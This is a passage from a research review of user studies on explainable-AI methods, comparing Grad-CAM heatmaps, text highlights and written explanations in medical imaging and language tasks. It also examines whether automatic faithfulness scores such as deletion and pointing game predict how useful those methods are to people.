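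The radiographers compared the heatmap with the places where they had seen an abnormality. In 144 comparisons, they agreed with it completely 22.2% of the time, partly 31.9% and not at all 45.8%. But their majority opinion matched the AI's verdict on 26 of the study's 30 sets, so in their view the AI often gave the right answer while highlighting the wrong place.

The heatmaps may still have been faithful, since the AI may have used something other than the visible injury. Or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what the AI used. The radiographers could also have been wrong, since the researchers had no independent diagnoses and treated the participants' majority opinion as the truth.

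Radiographers trusted the AI more when they agreed with its heatmap, with a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.58. Their agreement with the AI's verdict was less closely related to trust, at 0.37. Trust was therefore related to the heatmap's plausibility, as in the experiments with lay people. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found a much weaker correlation, 0.087, between clinicians' trust and how far the AI's reasons overlapped with their own. That analysis included only images on which the clinician and the AI had made the same diagnosis, and doctors may care less about the reasons once they agree on the answer.

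Rainey and colleagues also asked the radiographers whether the AI would change their minds. In 216 responses, they said yes twice and maybe 35 times. Rarely changing their minds protects them from wrong advice, but it also means that correct advice would rarely help. The radiographers only reported what they would do, though, so the AI may sway them more in practice. Kraft and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Gaube and others (2021) that clinicians can express scepticism about an AI's advice and still rely on it.

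Surgeons have also given heatmaps low ratings. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (Khan, Adams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons in 12 countries about an AI that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw the same picture with five kinds of additional information, in random order. A heatmap of the areas important to the AI's output received the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62. A map of the AI's certainty about each area received the highest, 4.18, followed by a percentage showing its certainty about each structure, at 4.08. The other two techniques showed how closely the picture resembled the AI's training examples.

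The heatmap came last, but its score was not significantly lower than those of the two techniques based on training examples. When the surgeons ranked the displays by preference, heatmaps did significantly worse than both displays of certainty, but not significantly worse than either of the others. The researchers drew the displays by hand with invented values, and nobody had to make a decision using a heatmap, so the survey measures what surgeons think of the idea of one.

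Some clinicians like heatmaps. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four. *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients that physicians helped to design. The physicians liked a simplified overlay that showed only the patches responsible for 90% of the risk score, and they liked being able to switch it off. These results measure trust and perceived quality, not whether the overlay improved anyone's decisions.

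### A plausible map can still tip a decision

A heatmap may have little effect on its own but make doctors more willing to accept other information from the AI. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to classify 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. Every lesion had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, which supplied the correct answer. The radiologists first classified the lesions without the AI. They then saw a heatmap, followed by the AI's prediction and its certainty, and could change their answer after each step.

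Radiologists were 75.0% accurate on their own and 75.3% accurate with the heatmap (p = 0.839). Their accuracy rose to 77.8% when they also saw the model's prediction and certainty (p = 0.045). When they changed an answer after seeing only the heatmap, the change was wrong 55% of the time.

The radiologists said that an AI certainty of 70–80%, together with a plausible heatmap, led them to revise their first decision. Three of the four valued the heatmap as a check on the AI's quality. They may have been using it to decide whether to trust the AI's certainty, even though they learned little about the lesion from the map.

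This could be a sensible use of a heatmap if implausible maps usually come with wrong predictions, but the study doesn't show that they do. The AI correctly identified 76% of the malignant lesions and 70% of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of about 73%. The radiologists were slightly more accurate without it. The displayed certainty came directly from the network's output scores, and a score of 80% doesn't guarantee that the network is right 80% of the time.

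At first, the radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive. The AI responded mainly to the border between a lesion and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists looked for features such as asymmetry. They became more comfortable with the heatmaps during the study, although it isn't clear whether they had learned to read them or just got used to them. One radiologist praised the computer aloud when he thought it was right and scolded it when he disagreed with it.

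These findings come from four people, so they are weak evidence about radiologists in general. The point about certainty and plausible maps is based on how the four described their own decisions, and the study didn't test different combinations of the two. An experiment could test them by showing the same prediction and certainty with either a plausible or an implausible map.

### The least popular explanation was not the worst

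*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared real heatmaps with written explanations and with no explanation. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw only the suggestion for 20 of the images, and also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap for another 20, a written explanation for another 20, and both for the last 20.

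The researchers told participants that they were working with four different AI models, but all the suggestions came from the same one. At the end, participants ranked the four versions from best (1) to worst (4).

| Explanation | Average rank | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 36.0 seconds |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 seconds |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 seconds |
| Heatmap and text | 2.05 | 43.1 seconds |

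Heatmaps ranked last, slightly below no explanation. On average, participants also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

Overall, the type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heatmaps. The AI had learned to write from real radiologists' reports, so its text read like one, and participants agreed with it too readily. Ranking the explanations by popularity would have favoured the type that caused the most over-reliance.

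Some kinds of written explanation may be safer than others. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) randomly assigned physicians to see either no AI advice or one of three kinds of text from a language model. Physicians did best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how medically correct each explanation was. Medical correctness differs from faithfulness, because an explanation can state correct medical facts without reflecting how the AI reached its answer. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and its explanations were poor. Participants caught the mistake more often with the explanations than without them. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs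 but gave highly rated explanations, and participants were more likely to agree with it.

The heatmaps followed the same pattern. When a good heatmap came with a wrong answer, or a poor heatmap with a right one, the doctors were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than with no explanation. A heatmap is useful to these doctors if it looks bad when the AI is wrong, because that warns them about the answer. A method that always highlights sensible anatomy would probably get better ratings and remove that warning.

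When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer, participants did best with heatmaps and text together. They were 4.5 points more accurate than with heatmaps alone and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. Perhaps they used the text to learn what the AI had supposedly found and the heatmap to check whether it was there. They also took the longest with the combination, about seven seconds more per X-ray than with no explanation. That is little extra time for a difficult case, but it would add about 12 minutes over 100 X-rays.

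### Explanations as a second check

A hospital might save time by using explanations only after a clinician has made a first decision. Kraft and colleagues tried this with eight professionals who mark brief disturbances called arousals in overnight sleep recordings. Each worked through about 12 hours of recordings, marking some without help, some with an AI that gave no explanation, and some with a transparent version. The transparent version showed the AI's confidence and highlighted the stretches of signal that had contributed to a detection, much like a heatmap. The AI's help was available either from the start or for reviewing marks the person had already made.

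When people used the AI for review, the transparent version improved the median accuracy of their individual marks by about 30% compared with the unexplained one. Transparency and review both took extra time, and most participants preferred the faster option of having help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

This is among the more encouraging results with professionals, but it doesn't show that the highlights helped. The transparent version differed from the other in several ways, and the confidence display may have caused much of the improvement. Kraft and colleagues also found the improvement when they judged accuracy by the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. Anyone who moves towards the AI's answers will tend to score better by that standard, whether or not another sleep clinic would agree.

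### Is explaining a single decision a false hope?

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer "false hope" to doctors making decisions about individual patients. They point out that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the AI, but not what the AI used in that part. Suppose an AI diagnoses pneumonia and the heatmap highlights part of the chest. That area may contain a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart and a large blood vessel. The AI may have used any of these, or a texture produced by the X-ray machine. The doctor has to guess, and will naturally assume that the AI used whatever the doctor considers important.

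Ghassemi and colleagues also argued that an explanation method can fail independently of the AI, so a doctor who sees a strange heatmap can't tell whether the AI or the explanation method is wrong. Explanations can help developers look for patterns across many cases, but a method that is informative on average may be misleading for an individual patient. They therefore recommended relying on thorough testing of the AI on varied groups of patients instead of on explanations of single decisions.

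Doctors can disagree about what a heatmap is highlighting. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists lung scans from 20 patients, with heatmaps from an AI that looks for cancer. When the radiologists described the highlighted areas, they agreed on the basic label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only 5 of 41. For three areas in benign cases that the AI had wrongly called malignant, most radiologists saw a nodule, and some used terms associated with cancer more often than they did for other benign cases. The heatmaps alone gave them little reason to reject the AI's mistakes. The cases were probably difficult, though, so the scans themselves may explain some of the disagreement.

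Many researchers still believe that doctors need explanations. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, write that clinicians must be able to interpret an AI's predictions and check them against their own knowledge to make informed decisions. One good reason for this view is that an AI may perform well on average and still fail on a particular patient, and the doctor can't tell from the average when this is happening. A test on patients from one hospital can also miss a shortcut that works only there. If a heatmap highlights a label on the edge of the X-ray, a doctor has a reason to look again, even without knowing whether the AI or the heatmap is at fault.

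So far, the evidence fits Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts better than the hope that heatmaps will routinely expose errors. Ud Din and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2025 and reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They found that heatmaps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinions of an AI, but the effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on example images or named concepts more often improved both opinions and decisions. They call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the study of four breast radiologists and the study of eight sleep professionals.

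The strongest evidence against dismissing heatmaps entirely comes from the eye doctors. Heatmaps seemed to help them with poor images, uncertain predictions and signs that are easy to miss. A hospital could offer heatmaps only in those cases, which might also avoid some of the false alarms on healthy eyes, but none of these studies tested this.

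## Does highlighted text have the same effect?

Radiologists who looked at the same heatmap of a lung scan often disagreed about what the highlighted area contained. Highlighted text mostly avoids this problem. If a program labels a restaurant review positive and colours the word "delicious", every reader knows what the program has marked. The highlight also has clear edges, because the program gives each word one score and one shade, whereas the colour on a photograph may spread from an object to its surroundings.

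Highlighted text has a difficulty that highlighted images don't, because readers have opinions about how much "delicious" or a full stop should matter. Nobody has such an opinion about a single pixel, which means nothing by itself. Readers also read the sentence themselves, so they have usually decided which words count before they interpret the colours.

### Equal colours, unequal importance

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether readers judge a word's importance by its colour alone. They showed 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews, with words coloured at random in stronger or weaker red. They presented the colours as the output of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, though there was no model. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the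 model. Because the colouring was random, any pattern in the ratings that the colours couldn't explain had to come from the readers or the display.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should. But among equally red words, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have larger coloured boxes, which may explain the rise. People also gave lower ratings to words in long sentences and higher ratings to words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. They were apparently confusing what had mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant noticed that a full stop was red but gave it only a 3, unsure why punctuation would be important.

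Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking program, and then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length mattered in all three experiments. A word's position in its sentence and its capital letters mattered only in German, and the effect of emotional meaning did not reappear with the real scores. The finding about length is fairly solid, but which other distortions appear probably depends on the language and the task.

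A word's neighbours can also change how important it seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar test on 100 people with sentences from Wikipedia, and again found that word length had an effect. They also looked at pairs such as "New York", in which software scores "New" and "York" separately although readers treat them as one name. With random colours, a moderately red word seemed more important if the word to its left was redder and belonged to the same phrase. If the redder neighbour was unrelated, the word seemed less important. With real scores, the word on the right had the influence within phrases instead, so a designer couldn't easily correct for it.

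Changing the display can help a little. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts, which gave every word the same drawing area, the effect of word length disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained. They also adjusted the colours to cancel the errors they expected readers to make. This stopped ratings from drifting upwards during the experiment, but it distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

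None of these participants reported whether they trusted the model, and none had to use it to make a decision. The experiments show that people can misread a text heatmap even if its scores are perfectly faithful, but they don't show that misreading it makes people accept bad answers.

### When common sense is no guide

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of whether its logic is sound. For example, the argument "all birds are animals and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is logically valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argued in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that this bias can also spoil tests of text explanations. If a model usually gives sensible answers, people can predict its output by working out the sensible answer themselves,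 and researchers may wrongly credit the highlights.

The researchers tested this with 123 people and two models that answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. One was an ordinary model. They had trained the other to follow the absurd rule of finding the question's last word in the passage and giving it as the answer. Participants tried to predict each model's answer and then saw what it was. Some also saw highlights on the ten words that scored highest under either input gradients or integrated gradients. The table shows how often participants predicted correctly, excluding each person's first 15 attempts.

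| Highlights | Ordinary model | Model with the absurd rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Input gradients | 79% | 69% |

Without highlights, people never worked out the absurd rule, even though they saw the model's real answer every time. Both kinds of highlights helped a great deal, more than image heatmaps usually do in forward prediction. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the highlights marked the words that had most influenced where the model's answer began and ended, and people saw them while making their predictions. They may have inferred the answer from the highlights without learning how the model worked. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment with cats and horses, by contrast, nobody saw a heatmap of the picture they were making a prediction about.

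Integrated gradients did better when common sense was a good guide to the model's answers, but input gradients did better when it wasn't. A researcher who tested only the ordinary model would have recommended the wrong method for finding a strange fault.

In a second experiment, 48 people compared the highlights of two models and chose the one they thought would perform better. They chose correctly between the ordinary model and the absurd one 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with input gradients. González and colleagues then replaced the absurd model with one that was merely worse, by about 20 points on a standard accuracy score. People still chose correctly 85% of the time with input gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier was an easy case, like the absurd model, but most people choosing between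 real models face a choice more like the second comparison.

Half of the comments on integrated gradients in that comparison were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open the possibility that the highlights were still faithful to the model, and suggest that an engineer might have made better use of them.

### Highlights beside a wrong answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues measured how highlights affect people's decisions. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the admission test for US law schools. They chose the examples so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, because earlier studies had mostly used AIs that were much more accurate than their users.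 In those studies, anything that made people agree with the AI would have looked like an improvement.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted with LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument based on a textbook, because no automatic method produced reasonable explanations.

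In a study by Bansal and colleagues, AI recommendations made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, for example, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported its label. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers concluded that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct.

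The book review results don't fit this conclusion. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw highlights were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and everyone learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues think participants noticed obvious errors early on and became wary. This resembles the difference between teapots and dog breeds in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where explanations did little harm when people could judge the answer for themselves.

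Highlighted text may also mislead people by letting them skip the rest of the text. A heatmap on a photograph can't do this, because a viewer takes in the whole photograph at a glance. Of the people who mentioned using the highlights on reviews, roughly three in ten said they used them to read faster. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI highlights only the praise, a hurried reader may never reach the complaint.

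### Why a helpful explanation can do harm

In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) compared highlights made by people with those made by software. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, either by highlighting the passage or in writing. Another 136 people then judged whether answers to such questions were correct. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, with one kind of explanation or none. The researchers told them that all the answers and explanations came from an AI.

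Participants rated human highlights as more helpful than either of the two kinds made by software, and scored them 1.2 points above integrated gradients on a five-point scale. But human highlights did not score significantly higher than a control that only marked the answer in the passage, so people may have valued being shown where to look more than being shown a reason.

The ratings did not predict how accurately people judged the answers. People who saw the least popular highlights, from integrated gradients, judged 81% of the answers correctly, compared with 79% for those who saw no highlights and 72% for those who saw human highlights. With about 15 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Pafla and colleagues found no significant effect of explanation type on accuracy. They did find that people who trusted the AI more tended to judge its answers less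 accurately, with a correlation of −0.38.

The study's design made that correlation likely. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so almost the only way to do better than others was to reject more wrong answers. They also filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, when anyone who had spotted several mistakes had good reason to distrust the AI. The AI was also wrong half the time, which favoured sceptics. To use invented figures, suppose a trusting user accepts 98% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, while a sceptic accepts 85% and 30%. If the AI is right half the time, the sceptic decides correctly in 77.5% of cases and the trusting user in 64%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the trusting user does better, by about 95% to 84%.

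The danger Pafla and colleagues describe doesn't depend on the correlation, though. One passage in their study was about the title Genghis Khan received after his death. The correct answer was "Khagan", but the AI answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty". Its highlights included the words "posthumously declared", which come just before that phrase in the passage. A reader who checks only those words and sees that they match the question may look no further, although "Khagan" appears earlier in the same sentence. Scattered, irrelevant highlights would have given the reader a reason to read the whole passage. An explanation of a wrong answer can only support that answer, so the more convincing it is, the less likely the reader is to notice the mistake. Kayser and colleagues saw the same pattern among doctors.

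### Explanations in whole sentences

Many people now get explanations from chatbots, which usually justify an answer without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people answers from a fictional AI to factual questions, chosen because most people get them wrong. Adding a written explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

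In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong ones only from 54.2% to 58.0%. Sensitivity, on the scale used earlier for HIVE, rose from 0.16 to 0.44. It was 0.54 when people saw arguments both for and against the answer, and 0.57 when they saw the model's full reasoning. Each group had only 25 people, so the order of these figures means little, but they don't support the paper's claim that ordinary explanations, though persuasive, are not informative.

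Explanations can also lead people to trust better answers more when they disclose an answer's weaknesses. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had 21 people compare pairs of AI answers in which one was better supported or more complete. Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons at first, and in 165 of 300 after reading truthful notes about both answers. Some of the notes nearly told participants which answer was better, for example by stating that an answer had no traceable origin.

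Like heatmaps, written explanations can look sensible beside a wrong answer and may not reflect how the model reached it. But a written explanation makes claims that a reader can check, whereas a heatmap only highlights part of the input. In the experiment with the fictional AI, one explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and they belonged to different questions from the rest, so the questions may account for some of the gap.

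## Can automatic scores replace tests with users?

Testing an explanation on people takes time, and researchers have to start again whenever they change the method or the model. Most therefore evaluate new heatmap methods with automatic scores, which require no participants. So far, these scores don't reliably show which heatmaps help people, as they would need to do to replace many user studies, partly because the common scores measure quite different things.

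### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that have become standard measures of faithfulness. *Deletion* removes the picture's pixels step by step, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records the probability that the model gives to its original label. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a low score is good. *Insertion* starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

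Suppose a model is 90% sure that a picture shows a goldfish, and we remove the picture in four equal pieces. (The numbers are invented.) If we follow one heatmap, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. If we follow another, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The first heatmap's deletion score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.9+0.3}{2}+\frac{0.3+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0.1}{2}+\frac{0.1+0}{2}\right)\approx 0.24$$

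and the second's is 0.54, because the second heatmap took longer to reach the pieces that the model needed.

The calculation assumes that removing a pixel takes information away and adds none. But the pixel has to be replaced with something, and the model responds to the replacement too. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that restoring an oval region on a plain background might lead a classifier to predict "balloon". They therefore used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in small blurred patches from their surroundings.

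How patches are removed can decide the result of a deletion test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared heatmaps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When the researchers replaced patches with a value darker than anything in the scans, Grad-CAM barely beat removing patches in random order, with a deletion score of 0.347 against 0.355 (lower is better). When they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer, so that it calculated its answer without them, Grad-CAM was clearly better than random order, at 0.336 against 0.512. The researchers think the dark patches were so unlike real scans that they disrupted the model wherever they appeared.

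A method can also score well because it resembles the test. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed this with three ways of scoring words in film reviews. One method deletes a word and records the change in the model's output, another replaces the word with likely alternatives, and the third uses blank filler. Each method won when the test altered words in the same way it did. Ju and colleagues concluded that such tests measure the similarity between two explanation methods, not faithfulness. That goes slightly too far, since a deletion score does measure how the model's output responds to one kind of removal. But a researcher who reports results for only one kind of removal can't claim to have found the most faithful method.

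### Agreement with a human-drawn box

Other scores compare the heatmap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the *pointing game*, in which software finds the heatmap's highest value and counts a hit if that point lies on the object. The score is the share of attempts that are hits. A later version, the energy pointing game, calculates what share of the heatmap's total value lies inside the box.

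These localisation scores assume that the model recognises an object from the object's own pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that the scores can mislead when the model relies on the surroundings instead. Suppose a network recognises cars largely by the road beneath them, and a faithful heatmap puts 70% of its total on the road and 30% on the car. The map's energy score is 0.3, and if its brightest point is on the road, it counts as a miss in the pointing game. A program that marks the most prominent object in any photograph, without consulting the network, could score close to 1. The scores therefore measure plausibility, and in this case the map scores lower because it is faithful.

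Models often don't use information that a person would consider essential. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then deleted the questions. The model's answer stayed the same 64% of the time. A faithful heatmap for many of those unchanged answers would barely colour the question, although a human reader would mark it as important.

A heatmap that matches the human-drawn boxes may have got the object's location from the picture rather than from the model, even though most heatmap methods never use the boxes. An edge filter doesn't use them either, and it can find the object quite well.

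### Sparseness and sensitivity

*Sparseness* measures how concentrated a heatmap is, on the assumption that people find a few marked areas easier to understand than many. A related score uses entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of the heatmap's total at pixel $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A map that puts its whole total on one pixel has an entropy of 0, and a map that spreads its total evenly over four pixels has an entropy of about 1.39. Low entropy therefore means a concise map, but not necessarily a correct one, since a single red dot in the wrong place also gets the best possible score.

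*Sensitivity* measures how much the heatmap changes when software alters the picture very slightly. *xai_evals* (2025), a software library, instead describes it as the change in the model's output. Researchers usually prefer low sensitivity because very different heatmaps for nearly identical pictures would confuse users. But a method that always draws the same red disc in the middle has a sensitivity of zero, even though its heatmaps don't depend on the model.

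A heatmap may also change because the model now relies on different words. Ju and colleagues built a two-part text model in which the first part selects some of the words and the second part sees only those, so they knew which words the answer depended on. They then searched for small rewordings that left the prediction unchanged. For 31.8% of the sentences from film reviews, they found a way to replace 10% of the words that made the model select an entirely different set. A faithful explanation should have changed completely in those cases, but a sensitivity score would have counted that change as a fault.

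### Learning to predict the model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues measured directly how useful explanations were, then checked whether automatic scores could have predicted the results. These are the experiments with huskies, leaves and foxes that Müller reviewed. They collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and kept about 240 for each of the three tasks after screening.

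In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for seven new pictures. While studying, some participants also saw heatmaps from one of six methods, and some saw only the predictions. Others saw an uninformative heatmap that marked eye-catching areas, in case any coloured overlay made people pay more attention.

Colin and colleagues showed no heatmaps during the test because a heatmap can give the answer away, as the highlights in González and colleagues' experiment may have done. If a method coloured every "wolf" picture red and every "husky" picture blue, people who saw the colours would predict the model's answers perfectly without learning anything about how it worked. Participants could still look back at the examples they had studied.

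The researchers defined usefulness after $K$ examples as a ratio:

$$\text{Usefulness}_K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with heatmaps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without heatmaps})}$$

A value of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. "Correct" means that the participant predicted what the model would answer, whether or not the model was right. In the task with huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background, people trained with Grad-CAM were correct 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three sessions. People trained without heatmaps were correct 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time. The overall score is roughly the average of the three ratios:

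$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7}+\frac{85.7}{66.2}+\frac{84.1}{62.9}\right)\approx 1.34$$

The table gives the scores for all the heatmaps. An asterisk marks those that were significantly better than no heatmap.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Input gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
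| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the picture) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the wolves, but its score of 1.10 for the leaves wasn't significant. It had the lowest score for the two species of fox, 0.90, though the differences there could be due to chance. Input gradients were among the worst methods for the wolves and among the best for the leaves. The uninformative heatmap never helped noticeably, so the gains in the first two tasks didn't come from colour alone.

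The ratios for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because a high baseline leaves less room for improvement. On the leaves, people without heatmaps already predicted correctly about 75% of the time, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33. On the wolves, perfect predictions would have scored about 1.63. Grad-CAM cut people's errors by roughly half on the wolves and by a little under a third on the leaves, a smaller difference than the ratios suggest.

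Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with deletion scores and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful in the two tasks where heatmaps helped. This agrees with the weak links that Nguyen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found between localisation scores and people's accuracy. But Colin and colleagues compared only six methods per task, and if deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, the result is weak evidence about whether truly faithful maps are more useful.

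Another automatic measure tracked the heatmaps' usefulness better. The researchers calculated how alike the areas marked for each of the two categories looked, using a score that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the areas looked, the less useful the heatmaps were, and the foxes' areas looked very much alike. This pattern is promising, but it is based on only three tasks. Checking similarity before a user study would take little effort and might show that a task is unsuitable for any heatmap.

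### Three kinds of test, three different answers

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared questionnaires, tests of people's abilities and automatic scores in one experiment. They analysed results from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. Participants first read about the heatmaps and had to pass a comprehension quiz.

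In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures from one ImageNet category with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of that category the classifier would label correctly, then predicted which of six more pictures it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust and their satisfaction with the explanations. The researchers also computed seven automatic scores for the same heatmaps. One score, monotonicity, measures whether the model's probability rises in line with the heatmap's values as pixels are restored.

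| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier (out of 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about further pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (high is good) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
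| Monotonicity (high is good) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |
| Entropy (low is good) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sparseness (low is good, according to the researchers) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity (low is good) | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 |
| Energy pointing game (high is good) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. People with Grad-CAM estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than either of the other groups, and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than people with LIME. Guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic scores. The questionnaires would therefore have given a developer no reason to prefer any method, and the automatic scores would probably have led them to choose the wrong one.

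Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may partly be due to how the researchers displayed the maps. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it. Everyone could, however, see the original picture above the map. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show that even Grad-CAM helped.

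### Scores that pointed the wrong way

Kares and colleagues also tested whether a better automatic score for a category's heatmaps was associated with better estimates of the classifier's accuracy on that category. They ran 21 tests, one for each combination of score and heatmap method, and 12 were significant. In seven of the 12, a better score was associated with worse estimates. Deletion and the energy pointing game were the only scores for which this never happened, but neither had a significant association with the estimates for all three heatmap methods.

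Two of the seven surprises may come from a misreading of sparseness. The researchers treated low sparseness as concise, which made Grad-CAM's maps the most concise and guided backpropagation's the least, the reverse of the order by entropy. If sparseness instead rises as a map becomes more concentrated, as the Gini index (a common measure of concentration) does, then the two scores agree, guided backpropagation did best on five of the seven scores, and seven of the 12 significant results were in the expected direction.

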